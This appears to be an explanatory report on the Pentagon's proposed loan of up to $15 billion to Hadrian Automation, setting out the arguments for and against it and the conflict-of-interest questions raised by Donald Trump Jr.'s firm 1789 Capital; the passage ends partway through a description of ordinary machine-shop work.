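# The Pentagon's proposed loan of up to $15 billion to Hadrian Automation

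## The reported loan and the parties to it

Hadrian Automation, of Torrance, California, makes precision parts for the defense and aerospace industries in factories where software and robots do much of the work. In *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was considering lending Hadrian $15 billion. One of Hadrian's investors is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner. The Pentagon disputed the figure, and Hadrian disputed the description. Nobody has announced a loan.

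ProPublica's reporters drew on interviews and government records, including Pentagon documents. According to those documents, the loan would pay for a dozen "automated factories" to increase production of munitions, drones and other equipment. Hadrian would build them with other defense companies and possibly some commercial ones. Dewey's article for the trade publication Tectonic, *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (2026), also lists submarine components among the products. If the full $15 billion went into construction and equipment, the average would be $1.25 billion per factory.

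Some of these details are better supported than others. The factories, the partners, the products and Pentagon staff's doubts about whether Hadrian can expand and hire fast enough all come from documents. Objections to the structure of the deal come from former Defense Department officials. For the $15 billion figure, ProPublica cites interviews and records together. An internal document can record the amount an applicant requested, an analyst's estimate of what twelve factories would cost, or a ceiling that nobody expects to reach. ProPublica's headline and first sentence give the figure as $15 billion without qualification, while a summary on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026), gives it as "as much as $15 billion". "Up to" is the safer phrase, since no public information settles whether the number is a target or a limit.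 Many outlets have repeated the number, but they took it from ProPublica, which is still the only source for it.

A White House official said that Hadrian had approached the Pentagon with the proposal, according to ProPublica reporting cited in Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026).

### Hadrian, the lending office and 1789 Capital

Chris Power, an Australian entrepreneur, founded Hadrian in 2020. According to the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, he saw the machining of aerospace and defense parts as one of the least automated and most exposed areas of American industry. Hadrian sells parts, and it also builds or runs production dedicated to a single customer or program, which it calls Factories-as-a-Service. One such customer is Lockheed Martin, a prime contractor (a company that sells whole weapons or vehicles to the government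 and buys parts from suppliers). Manufacturing Dive reports that Hadrian will work at Lockheed's site in Grand Prairie, Texas, to speed up production of parts for Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down other missiles. Power told reporters that the Navy was putting $900 million into a $2.4 billion effort to make submarine parts, according to Defense Daily. Much of this work is recent, and ProPublica called Hadrian's track record "largely untested".

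The lender would be the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), a Pentagon office that dates from the Biden administration and finances companies whose products matter to national security. Congress has authorized it to make loans, guarantee loans by private lenders (promising to pay if the borrower does not) and give technical assistance. According to Dewey, venture capital is an expensive way to build factories because investors who take big risks want big returns. A cheap government loan gets the factory built, and private money and large contracts are then supposed to follow. Among other limits, Congress barred the office from financing projects with only military uses. The office's director would have to approve a loan to Hadrian. *Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter piece that draws on ProPublica's article, identifies the director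 as David Lorch, a political appointee. Lorch previously worked at Cerberus, the private equity firm that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg founded.

1789 Capital is a venture capital firm, meaning it buys shares in young private companies and hopes to sell them later for much more. It started in 2022, and Trump Jr. joined as a partner in November 2024, days after his father won the presidential election. According to *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026), the firm says it looks for American companies that rebuild industrial capacity at home and reduce dependence on China. It bought into Hadrian in 2025 and again in August 2026. A spokesperson describes the holding as a "minority stake", meaning less than half, but the firm has not disclosed the size.

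### Loans, equity and valuation

A company that needs money for a factory can borrow it or sell equity, meaning shares in the company. If it borrows, it must repay the full sum on a schedule, with interest, whether or not the factory makes money. The lender is owed only the amount set in the contract, even if the company becomes ten times as valuable. Buyers of equity become part owners, so they gain or lose with the business, and the company doesn't have to repay them.

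Hadrian has raised money both by selling shares and by borrowing. In July 2025 it announced $260 million in new capital, which Hadrian (2025) described as a sale of shares together with a factory-expansion loan facility arranged by the bank Morgan Stanley. The $1.37 billion that Hadrian (2026) announced in August 2026 was all equity. That round was its Series D, the label investors use for a fourth major sale of shares.

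The Pentagon can also combine loans with share purchases. When it backed MP Materials, the leading US producer of rare earths, it bought $400 million of preferred stock (shares with priority over ordinary ones) and lent $150 million through the OSC, according to *Inside the MP Materials Deal* (Mason, Sainz et al.). Taxpayers therefore own part of the company and stand to gain if it does well. ProPublica's reporting on Hadrian concerns a loan. The OSC's authority to ask for shares is in dispute. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Congress has told the office it lacks that authority. On a plain loan, the government as lender can at best get its money back with interest. Shareholders, including 1789 Capital, would collect the gains if the factories succeeded.

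The third recurring term, valuation, is the price investors pay for each share in a private company multiplied by its total number of shares. Hadrian's Series D valued the company at $7.87 billion. If that figure includes the new money, as valuations commonly do, the investors got about 17 percent of the company for their $1.37 billion. The valuation reflects what a small group of investors thought the future business was worth when they invested, not the value of Hadrian's cash or machine tools.

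Nearly every account of the loan points out that $15 billion is almost twice Hadrian's value. The ratio is about 1.9 at the August valuation, but that valuation was nearly five times the one from January (Dina, 2026, *Hadrian raises $1.37bn at a near-$8bn defence valuation*). At January's price, the same loan would have been roughly nine times the company's value. The ratio does show that the loan would be enormous for a business of this size. But it is a poor guide to what the government could recover if Hadrian failed, because a share price set in good times tends to collapse when a company fails.

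### What the Pentagon and Hadrian dispute

Kimmins reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the talks were in "early stages" and disputed that the deal was for $15 billion. The spokesperson added that the size under discussion was not extraordinary, because the department had agreed to multibillion-dollar deals with other companies but had not yet announced them.

The Pentagon denied only the reported figure. It did not give another or deny that it was discussing a loan with Hadrian, and no account of its reply has it disputing the dozen factories or the staff concerns. The remark about size may narrow the range a little. The largest deal the OSC has announced under the current administration is a $1.5 billion conditional loan commitment to Wolfspeed, a maker of semiconductor components. A conditional commitment is a signed agreement to lend once the borrower meets stated conditions, so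 no money has moved yet. If the sum for Hadrian were around $1.5 billion, the spokesperson could have pointed to Wolfspeed. Pointing instead to unannounced deals worth billions makes more sense if the sum is larger. This is a guess based on a guarded answer, though, and is too rough to distinguish $4 billion from $14 billion.

Hadrian's reply is less clear. The company did not respond to ProPublica before publication, according to Raw Story. Three days later, *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reported that Hadrian said ProPublica's report mischaracterized the talks and that the proposed loan was meant for a consortium of manufacturers from across American industry, not for one company. Faisal does not quote the company or say where it made the statement. The next day, *Trump Jr.-Linked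 Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan* (The Intellectualist, 2026), in a Substack newsletter, similarly paraphrased the company as saying the talks were about a broader industrial partnership. Both sources are weak, and the exact wording of Hadrian's claim matters a good deal.

If the paraphrases are accurate, Hadrian denies that it would be the only company to get the money. It does not deny, in either version, that talks are under way, that it is a party to them, or that the figure is $15 billion. Its disagreement with ProPublica is also smaller than the word "mischaracterized" suggests, because ProPublica had already reported that other companies would be partners in the factories.

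Who would owe the money remains in dispute. If each member of a consortium borrowed its own share, Hadrian's debt might be a fraction of the total, and comparing the full loan with the company's valuation would be much less meaningful. If Hadrian borrowed the whole sum and paid the other manufacturers for their part of the work, the government would depend on one young company for repayment. Either arrangement could be called a "consortium". The White House official said Hadrian brought the proposal to the Pentagon, but that doesn't establish who would borrow, since a company can propose a loan on behalf of a group.

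There is some reason to read Hadrian's denials narrowly. In June 2026 the company denied a report that it was discussing a $1 billion funding round, according to PYMNTS's *AI Factory Startup Hadrian Denies Reported $1 Billion Funding Round* (2026), but about six weeks later it announced that it had raised $1.37 billion. The denial may have been accurate at the time, or it may have concerned the terms and not the existence of talks.

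### Where the matter stood in early December 2026

The loan was still a proposal. As of 25 November, nobody had announced an approval, according to International Business Times' *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup In Talks For Reported $15 Billion Pentagon Loan* (2026), and an administration official whom Faisal cites called the plan "extremely early stage". On 30 November, the trade site Defense One republished ProPublica's investigation as Faturechi and Davis's *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (2026), a headline that still described the loan as a possibility. No further statement from the Pentagon or Hadrian had surfaced in the first days of December.

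The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the loan has not progressed. The Pentagon says it has agreed to other large deals without announcing them, so an agreement with Hadrian could exist for some time before outsiders heard of it. The next step would probably be a conditional commitment, and the Pentagon still would not release the money until Hadrian, or the consortium, met the conditions.

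Most of what a banker would ask about first is not public:

- The borrower. It could be Hadrian, a subsidiary, a joint company or several manufacturers separately.
- The interest rate. On a balance of $15 billion, each percentage point is worth $150 million a year, so a rate below what private lenders would charge amounts to a large subsidy.
- The term, meaning how many years the borrower has to repay, and whether payments start before the factories have anything to sell.
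- The collateral, meaning the property the government could seize if payments stopped. Buildings and machine tools are the obvious candidates, but a factory fitted out for missile parts may not have many other buyers.
- The sites and the partner companies. Dewey has the factories spread across the country, but neither the Pentagon nor Hadrian has named the locations or the other manufacturers.

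## The case for lending to Hadrian

The Pentagon has not published its reasons for considering the loan. Chris Power, Hadrian's chief executive, made the fullest case for it in testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee on 29 April 2025, nineteen months before the loan became public. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Made in the USA* (2025), he argues that the United States is forgetting how to manufacture, that the workers who still know how are retiring, and that only highly automated factories can make up the loss. Such factories cost a great deal before they earn anything, and a government loan would help cover those early costs.

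### Orders have outrun production

Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year, and the Pentagon wants 2,000. *On the State of the Defense Industrial Base*, Michael Duffey's (2026) testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's head of acquisition, also describes an agreement to quadruple capacity for THAAD interceptors. Large orders then followed, and by the summer of 2026 Lockheed's seven-year Patriot contract had reached $58.6 billion and its THAAD contract nearly $35 billion, according to *Headlines*, from the newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition. In October the trade site Breaking Defense reported a $24.4 billion Navy deal with Raytheon for SM-6 missiles, according to a summary by Newsroom America. The three deals total about $118 billion, though the Patriot figure could still change in negotiation. Even with these orders, Lockheed expects to triple its Patriot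 capacity only by the end of 2030.

ProPublica reported that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have left the military severely short of some munitions, though it was unclear whether Hadrian's factories would address those shortages.

Submarine production is also behind. The Navy wants two new Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but as of June 2025 its shipbuilders were working at half that pace, according to Shelby Oakley's testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress (*Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, 2026). Both Virginias the Navy accepted in 2025 were more than three years late. In July 2026 the Navy ordered nine more, along with five Columbia-class submarines, in contracts worth $76.6 billion (Ceder, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*, 2026). The Navy now aims to reach its delivery goals in 2031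 or 2032 (Willett, *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*, 2026).

Suppliers are part of the reason. A shipyard assembles a submarine in a set order, so one missing fitting can delay every later step. Oakley notes that the Navy counts how many of these "sequence critical" parts arrive on time and in full. A later GAO report traced delays in the Virginia program to late materials and too few experienced workers, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition. Executives at Electric Boat, one of the two yards that build submarines, had earlier called their supply chain "very fragile", Inside Defense reported.

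Some suppliers are keeping up. BAE Systems makes the propulsors that drive Virginia-class submarines through the water, and it is meeting the Navy's target of two sets a year, according to *BAE Systems nets $138M deal for Virginia-class submarine propulsors* (Bahtic, 2026). Repair work has improved too. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy cut maintenance delays by 40% and got ten submarines delivered or back in service within a year. So the shortage is serious, but it is limited to particular parts and companies.

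### Too few machinists

Power attributes the shortage to a dwindling supply of workers who can make the parts. Much of the work is CNC machining, in which computer-controlled tools cut metal to shape. Someone still has to program the cuts, clamp the metal and notice when a part is drifting out of tolerance. Power told the subcommittee that it normally takes 10 to 20 years to train a skilled defense worker, and that most of the skilled workforce was in its late 50s and early 60s. A small shop that supplies a prime contractor may depend on a handful of such people, and could lose the ability to make a part if a couple of them retire.

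Official evidence supports the general picture better than his numbers. Duffey counted more than 400,000 open jobs in defense manufacturing. Oakley found that shipbuilders struggle to recruit and keep welders, pipefitters and machinists, that many suppliers also have workforce problems, and that skilled workers are retiring while fewer new ones train. At a House hearing in September 2026, the Pentagon's industrial base chief asked for more welders and machinists, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Rebuilding Defense Industrial Base Requires Skilled Labor*.

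None of this confirms that most skilled workers are near retirement. Representative Ken Calvert, in remarks on the skilled trades, cited an American Welding Society estimate that about 20 percent of welders are approaching retirement, though the share may differ for machinists.

Hadrian tries to put as much of the machinist's skill as possible into software, so that beginners can do useful work. Power said the company trains new workers in 30 days and makes them ten times more productive. He also said "100 percent" of its workforce had never set foot in a factory before joining. He presumably meant shop-floor workers, since Hadrian was advertising for manufacturing engineers and "Manufacturing Leaders" three months later.

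All of these figures come only from Hadrian, as does its statement that it can bring a factory online in under six months. Power's testimony does not give a baseline for the tenfold claim, and ten times the output of an average machine shop would be much less than ten times that of a good one. The 30 days and the 10 to 20 years are also not directly comparable, because an experienced machinist can work out how to make a part from an unfamiliar drawing, while a Hadrian trainee may only need to run a process that somebody else designed.

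If the figures are even roughly right, though, they matter a great deal. The Pentagon's Accelerated Training in Defense Manufacturing program expects to graduate 1,000 workers a year in welding, machining and other trades, which is few compared with 400,000 vacancies. Hadrian expected its factory in Mesa, Arizona, to create 350 jobs. Twelve factories of that size would employ 4,200 people, who would do the work of 42,000 at ten times normal productivity.

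Automated machining at great scale has some precedent, though in China and in another industry. Kevin Czinger, the founder of a rival manufacturer called Divergent, testified beside Power that the electronics maker Foxconn went from a couple of hundred CNC machines to 150,000 automated ones by 2016, backed by more than $100 billion from Apple. But Foxconn's success is only partial evidence for Hadrian's method, because phone makers need millions of identical parts, while defense orders are often small and varied.

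Higher pay would be a simpler remedy, but in the short run a raise at one yard can draw scarce workers away from another. A factory that turns beginners into productive workers adds to the total supply. Oakley names wages as a key cause of the worker shortage, and one submarine builder told GAO that Navy-funded raises had already helped it recruit and keep people. Representatives of a nearby yard that builds Coast Guard ships, though, said it lost several workers in two weeks to a neighbor that had raised wages.

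### Why the government would lend

Companies hesitate to build factories for orders that may not come. Duffey blames fluctuating budgets, shifting priorities and the stopgap spending bills that Congress passes when it misses its deadlines. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Defense Production Act to Be Part of Re-Industrialization Strategy* reports that a speaker at a House Armed Services hearing said industry was hesitating because the Pentagon was very late in signing contracts that Congress had authorized in 2023. But the military cannot wait for a war to prove the demand. A 2025 U.S. Senate hearing on mobilization opened with a reminder that preparing industry takes years of peacetime work.

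The missile contracts of 2026 weaken this part of the case somewhat. Lockheed now has seven years of orders, and a supplier with a firm share of them could use that contract to get a bank loan. The argument is stronger for suppliers further down the chain, whose orders may cover much shorter periods, and for products such as drones, where the military's plans change quickly.

Debt is also cheaper than venture capital. The dozen factories would cost an average of $1.25 billion each. Venture investors who funded one and wanted a return of 20 percent a year would need their stake to be worth about $4.5 billion after seven years. A lender charging 5 percent would be owed less than $1.8 billion at that point, even if the borrower had paid nothing along the way. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a factory with modest, steady profits can be worth building with low-interest debt but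 not with venture capital.

If the government charges less interest than the risk warrants, taxpayers pay the difference. The economic argument for the loan is that taxpayers also get a country that can replace its missiles in a war, a benefit a private lender can't collect on. Adam Hersh, an economist whom the Democrats called to the same hearing as Power, testified that many economists now think industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) can work. But he said it requires a capable civil service, which he thought the administration was dismantling.

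The OSC has used similar reasoning for another loan. In 2026 it signed a conditional commitment to lend up to $820 million to Performance Drone Works, a drone maker. Defense Tech and Acquisition reports that the loan is meant to relieve "critical component bottlenecks" across the American drone industry, and that the new plant would supply several manufacturers, not just the borrower. A Hadrian factory that made parts for many weapons programs would fit the same description.

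Supporters also expect public money to attract private investment. Hadrian has already attracted some, although it came before the public money. JPMorgan Chase's security and resiliency initiative was an anchor investor in Hadrian's August share sale, according to *Manufacturing company Hadrian valued at almost US$8 billion in latest funding round* (Srivastava, 2026). This may show that professional investors have examined the business and like it, or that Hadrian can raise money without the Pentagon. Both readings are fair, and the choice between them depends on how much faster the country needs Hadrian to grow.

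### Why a dozen factories at once

Power told the subcommittee in April 2025 that the United States was on a "5-to 8-year clock" with China threatening Taiwan, which means 2030 to 2033. His timetable is the best reason for building the factories in parallel, though he was not discussing this loan. At Hadrian's claimed speed of six months each, twelve factories built one after another from the start of 2027 would take until the end of 2032. At a more ordinary eighteen months each, the last would open in the mid-2040s.

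There is also some logic in expanding several product lines together, because doubling the supply of one missile component achieves little if another is still scarce. Twelve plants could share software and training methods, and a prime contractor might trust a new supplier with more work if it knew that a second plant could take over when the first had trouble.

Building one factory at a time lets the builder learn from the first before paying for the second. The Navy's Constellation-class frigate shows the risk of committing too early. According to Oakley, the Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before finishing the basic design, and in November 2025 it canceled work on four of them. If Hadrian's standard factory has a flaw, building a dozen at once would repeat it in every one. The Pentagon could get much of the speed at less risk by funding three or four plants first and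 releasing the rest of the money once those were producing good parts on time. No published detail shows whether it is considering this.

### From a shortage to $15 billion

The argument so far supports using public credit to build more capacity. It offers much less guidance on what kind of capacity to build, how much, or which company should own it, so someone could accept the argument and still not know whether Hadrian should get this loan.

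Machining is one bottleneck among several. Duffey testified at length about critical minerals and solid rocket motors, for which the Pentagon agreed to put $1 billion into an L3Harris business. More machined parts will not produce more missiles if the motors are late. Power's own example of the labor shortage was a shipbuilder who couldn't hire enough welders. An automated machining plant helps that shipbuilder only where machined parts can replace welded work or free up people who know how to weld.

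The amount is even harder to justify from public evidence. The Pentagon has invested more than $10 billion in the submarine industry since fiscal year 2018, and Oakley reports that it still has no estimate of the total it needs. Navy officials told GAO that the total would be significantly higher but that they couldn't quantify it. The two studies behind their recent funding requests did not compare alternatives, including doing nothing. That work covers submarines but not munitions or drones, which the loan would also support. The work gives no basis for a sum like $15 billion.

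Hadrian estimated the investment in its Mesa factory at $200 million. At that price, $15 billion would buy 75 factories, but the plan is for twelve, which works out to about six times the cost of Mesa for each. The proposed plants may be far larger or may assemble whole weapons, or the total may include the partners' equipment. Neither the Pentagon nor Hadrian has explained the difference.

Hadrian has working factories, customers and recent backing from large investors, which many startups lack, but it is not the only candidate. Czinger offered the subcommittee a nationwide network of Divergent factories that could each make parts for many industries, and Breaking Defense reported in October on a new shipyard for Virginia-class components from the defense company Anduril. According to the opening statement at the Senate hearing, the country mobilized 20,000 companies before the Second World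 War. The OSC itself plans to lend to several makers of drone components, including Performance Drone Works. Hadrian reportedly describes the proposal as a consortium, which would partly answer the objection to relying on one company if the other members received a substantial share of the money.

Supporters would also have to show what the loan would add. Srivastava reports that Hadrian already plans to spend the $1.37 billion from August on new factories, research and more production. If each new plant cost as much as Mesa, that money could pay for six more without a federal loan. The case for the loan therefore depends on the factories that private investors would not finance, or would finance too late.

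## The case against the loan

The objections to the loan come from three groups. In documents that ProPublica reviewed, Pentagon staff doubted that Hadrian could grow and hire fast enough. Former Defense Department officials object to how the deal would tie the company to the government, and to the OSC taking on the deal at all. Democratic members of Congress object that the president's son stands to profit. Each objection could be right even if the others are wrong. For example, Hadrian could make excellent parts even if the loan's terms were bad for taxpayers, and a loan on fair terms could still enrich the president's son.

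The staff's doubts are the most practical, because a factory without enough workers can't earn the money to repay its loan. But a lender's staff is supposed to look for weaknesses in an application, so their doubts don't show that they wanted to reject it.

### Lender and main customer

Kimmins reports that the former officials think the loan's size and structure could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayer money. Erfan summarizes their argument as a loop in which public money builds the factories, public contracts provide their work, and Hadrian repays the loan with income from those contracts. The government would be both the lender and the main customer, either directly or through prime contractors such as Lockheed. Faisal writes that the government is already in effect Hadrian's only major customer.

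The government normally pays for factories through the price of what they make. The price of any missile includes a share of the cost of the maker's buildings and machines. But lending to a supplier gives the government conflicting interests, because a buyer wants low prices and the freedom to go elsewhere, while a lender wants the borrower to stay busy and profitable.

Suppose one factory costs $1.25 billion, the average for the dozen, and Hadrian borrows all of it for 15 years at 5 percent. (Apart from the $1.25 billion, the numbers in this example are invented.) The loan payments are about $120 million a year, and wages, metal and other running costs are another $200 million. The Pentagon buys everything the factory makes for $330 million a year, which leaves Hadrian $10 million. Then a rival offers the same parts for $300 million. An ordinary customer would switch and save $30 million,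 or use the offer to negotiate a lower price. If the Pentagon switches, it also saves $30 million a year, but the factory has no income and the government stops receiving $120 million a year in loan payments.

Hadrian's managers can make the same calculation. Without the loan, they couldn't charge more than the rival's $300 million, but with it they could ask for up to $420 million before the government would do better to switch to the rival.

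In practice the government's position would be somewhat stronger than this, because it could seize and sell the factory, or other customers might use the capacity. Dewey says the OSC's loans typically come with a dual-use mandate, meaning the product should have civilian as well as military buyers, so that the borrower doesn't rely too heavily on government contracts. A factory that sold half its parts to airliner makers could keep making some loan payments after it lost a military order.

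The example also treats the government as a single decision-maker, but the OSC lends, the armed services buy weapons, and prime contractors buy many of the parts. A purchasing manager at Lockheed gains nothing by protecting the OSC's loan and would probably take the cheaper part. That helps keep prices down but makes the loan riskier, since no buyer has to keep Hadrian's factories busy. Any pressure to favor Hadrian would more likely come from senior officials who answer for both the missile shortage and the loan.

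The former officials also worry about fairness to competitors, according to The Intellectualist, because the government would have a financial interest in a company whose bids it might have to judge against theirs. A competitor that lost a close contest would have reason to wonder whether the evaluators had favored Hadrian to protect the loan.

Repayment would not prove that the loan had been a good idea. If the Pentagon overpaid for Hadrian's parts by $50 million a year, Hadrian could make every payment on time and the loan would show no loss, but taxpayers would still lose that money through the budget for buying weapons.

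The government would also find it hard to let Hadrian fail. Suppose Hadrian has borrowed $9 billion, the factories are half built, and it needs $3 billion more to finish them. If the government refuses, the half-built factories would sell for $2 billion, and it would lose $7 billion. If it lends the extra $3 billion, the finished factories would earn enough to repay $8 billion of the $12 billion total, and it would lose $4 billion. Officials who only wanted to limit the loss would lend again, even though the project was a failure. Hadrian would know this from the start, so it would have less reason to be careful with the first $9 billion.

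Supporters can reply that large customers often finance their suppliers, because they know what they will order and may want the capacity sooner than the supplier could pay for it. Apple's backing of Foxconn, which Kevin Czinger described to Congress, is an example. So the Pentagon's being both lender and customer isn't enough to rule out the loan. But Apple risks its own shareholders' money and has to sell its phones against competitors, which limits how long it can overpay a supplier. The Pentagon faces much less of that pressure. The comparison seems to support lending to suppliers as long as the Pentagon keeps a second maker for each important part, but it offers much less support for lending $15 billion to one company.

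### So much lending to one company

Dewey names six other companies that have received OSC loans or conditional commitments under the current administration, totaling about $4 billion. A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would be nearly four times that total. Because the Pentagon also has unannounced deals, Hadrian's share of the office's lending may be smaller than it appears from these figures.

Lending the same money to more companies would make a very large loss less likely, though it wouldn't necessarily reduce the average loss. If every borrower has a 10 percent chance of failing and repaying nothing, the expected loss is $1.5 billion whether the OSC makes one loan of $15 billion or ten of $1.5 billion. But the chance of losing everything on the single loan is one in ten, while the chance of losing even half the money on ten loans is about one in 600 if failures are independent. Failures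 among defense manufacturers wouldn't be independent, because a cut in missile orders would hurt all of them. Spreading the money therefore protects mainly against problems particular to one company, such as a flaw in Hadrian's software or the loss of its chief executive. This objection would be much weaker if the loan went to a consortium whose members each owed their own share, as Hadrian's reported reply might mean.

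Cheap credit for one manufacturer can also hurt its competitors. If Hadrian paid three percentage points less interest than a rival, it would save about $37 million a year on each $1.25 billion factory. It could then underbid machine shops that were just as efficient. Some of them might close, leaving the Pentagon with fewer suppliers in a war.

According to Raw Story, a former official familiar with the OSC warned that so large a loan could damage the office's credibility with the incoming Congress, and complained that some senior leaders appeared to treat the office as "a pot of money" for deals outside its remit. This is the opinion of one anonymous person, but it fits with the way the administration has bought shares in companies. *‘This pushes the boundaries’* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the White House helped the Pentagon write the legal justification for government stakes in more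 than half a dozen companies. Bloomberg Government's *Private Sector Investment Heats Up at US Agencies* (2026) describes federal loans and share purchases more generally as "blurring the traditional roles of the public and private sectors". If Congress reacted to the Hadrian loan by restricting the OSC, makers of magnets and drones could lose a source of credit because of a deal they had no part in.

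### Other ways to pay for the factories

Someone who accepts these arguments might still think the country needs more capacity to make munitions and submarine parts. The Pentagon has at least four other ways to pay for that capacity, and could combine them.

Lending in stages, a few factories at a time, would be the smallest change to the reported plan. If Hadrian failed after the first three factories, the loss would be at most $3.75 billion, a quarter of the full sum. Officials could also threaten more believably to stop lending, because they would have less money already lent to protect. The disadvantage is delay, since Hadrian couldn't safely order machine tools or recruit for the next factories until it knew the money was coming.

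The Pentagon could also lend to several manufacturers. The OSC already does this with drones, where it has also made a $450 million conditional commitment to Neros, a rival of Performance Drone Works. If one of them fails or raises its prices, the Pentagon can buy from the other. An older program spreads the money among private investment funds, whose managers, rather than Pentagon officials, can decide which companies to back. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon OKs first batch of private capital funds for loan program*, reported that the Pentagon had approved a group of these funds to steer capital toward technologies such as AI and microelectronics. But probably few such funds could finance a billion-dollar factory.

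Under a purchase commitment, private lenders or investors would finance the factory. The Pentagon might promise to buy 50,000 valves a year for seven years at a fixed price, and Hadrian could borrow from a bank against that promise. If the factory never worked, the Pentagon would pay nothing and the bank would take the loss, so the bank would have a strong reason to check whether Hadrian could find the workers. But if the military needed a different valve in the third year, the Pentagon would have to keep buying the old one or pay to cancel the contract. The bank would also charge more interest than the government, and Hadrian would pass some of that cost on in its prices.

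Finally, the government could own the factories and hire Hadrian to run them. If Hadrian did badly, the Pentagon could replace it without a bankruptcy, and the public would keep the buildings and machines. The Army has already given Hadrian a contract to set up a manufacturing facility at Red River Army Depot in Texas, GovCon Wire reports, although the government may not own the equipment there. Congress would have to fund the full cost of a government-owned factory, but only the expected loss on a loan. Direct funding can also go wrong. Investigating an Army-funded General Dynamics artillery factory, ProPublica found that the Army had made no-bid awards without knowing whether the planned machines could do the work.

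Hadrian can already raise private money, so purchase commitments look like the best place to start, with a staged loan for whatever private lenders won't cover. This would probably be slower than building a dozen factories at once, and someone who expects a war over Taiwan around 2030 might reasonably think it too slow.

### The president's son

In a letter released in January 2026, ten months before the Hadrian report, Democratic senators asked the Pentagon whether conflicts of interest had affected its loans to and contracts with companies linked to Trump Jr. (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). They quoted Kedric Payne of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, on an earlier OSC loan to another 1789 company, the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. Payne said he did not know for certain whether the president had influenced that loan, but that it fell under a "cloud of conflicts of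 interest".

Payne's point doesn't require proof that anyone intervened, because a conflict of interest exists whenever a decision-maker has a personal reason to prefer one outcome. A judge should step aside from a case about her son's company even if she would rule fairly, because nobody else can check whether the connection affected her ruling.

The OSC's director, a political appointee, would approve the Hadrian loan, rather than President Trump himself. According to Erfan, the Pentagon's documents on the loan mention the August share sale, in which 1789 took part. An official who knows about that investment can see, without any pressure from the White House, that refusing the loan might hurt his career. Junior staff with doubts about Hadrian have the same worry and less protection. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites reports that Trump Jr. helped screen candidates for top Pentagon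 jobs after the 2024 election, so some of their superiors may partly owe him their positions.

It is unclear how much Trump Jr. could gain, because neither the size of 1789's stake in Hadrian nor his share of 1789's profits is known. At the August valuation, each 1 percent of Hadrian is worth about $79 million.

The appearance of favoritism could do harm even if every official acted properly. A founder who sees 1789's companies winning federal loans may decide that an investment from 1789 would help the company more than a better product. If enough founders believe this, 1789 can invest in whichever defense startups it wants.

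Kimmins reports that the Pentagon says political connections play "absolutely no role" in its funding decisions, and that Trump Jr.'s lawyer says his client had no part in Hadrian being considered. Even if both denials are completely true, they rebut only an accusation of interference, not the argument about appearance and incentives. Some Democrats do allege interference. *Lawmakers Demand Answers After the White House Initiated a $620M Loan* (Faturechi, 2026) reports that a group of them wrote in June 2026 that news coverage of the Vulcan loan revealed "a staggering level of corruption and influence". That claim needs evidence about what officials did, and evidence about Vulcan would not settle what happened with Hadrian.

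Democrats have a political interest in attacking the president's family, but Warren also criticized the OSC under President Biden for using consultants who still worked for investment firms that could benefit from their advice.

The best reply is that the Pentagon would lose many capable suppliers if it refused every company with politically connected investors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that AI-related defense contractors have given generously to elected officials. Hadrian's August investors also included T. Rowe Price, Apollo and Andreessen Horowitz, according to GovCon Wire. Turning the company down because of one minority shareholder would penalize all of them. But a private company can usually choose its investors, and Hadrian took 1789's money twice.

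This reply is a good argument against a broad ban, but critics could ask for much narrower conditions that would still let Hadrian borrow. A rule could cover only the president's immediate family. The Pentagon could have outside bankers review the loan and could require 1789 to disclose its stake. It could also ask 1789 to sell its shares before Hadrian received any money, though a large stake in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

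## How Hadrian's factories make parts

Hadrian can repay a large loan only if its factories make good parts for less than customers pay for them. The company advertises production up to ten times faster than usual and at as little as half the usual cost. Whether that is plausible depends on how an ordinary machine shop spends its time, and cutting metal is often a small part of it.

### One part in an ordinary machine shop

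Suppose a missile maker orders 20 aluminum housings, each 20 centimeters long, to protect electronics. Most of the steps in this example follow the account of a typical shop in Not Boring's *Hadrian*, a sponsored newsletter article from 2022 whose author's fund had invested in Hadrian. The missile maker sends a 3D computer model of the housing, along with the type of metal and the tolerances, which are how far each dimension may stray from its target.

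Someone at the shop studies the design and works out a price by estimating how long each surface will take to cut and which features will be hard to make. Many shops still type this information into spreadsheets by hand, according to MTDCNC's *Hexagon advances digital manufacturing with AI powered solutions*. If the customer accepts the price, the shop finds a free slot on a machine, often using paper and email.

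A programmer then chooses the cutting tools, their speeds and the paths they will follow. CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software turns these choices into G-code, the line-by-line instructions that run a CNC machine. Someone also has to decide how to clamp the block of aluminum and when to turn it over. The clamps must hold it still without bending a thin wall, because a wall cut while bent springs out of shape when the clamps come off.

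Setting up the machine can take longer than any other step. A machinist fits the clamps, loads and measures the tools, and tells the machine exactly where the block sits. The machinist then cuts a first housing, measures it, corrects the program and tries again. Tools wear down by a few microns (thousandths of a millimeter) as they cut, and a good machinist notices and compensates.

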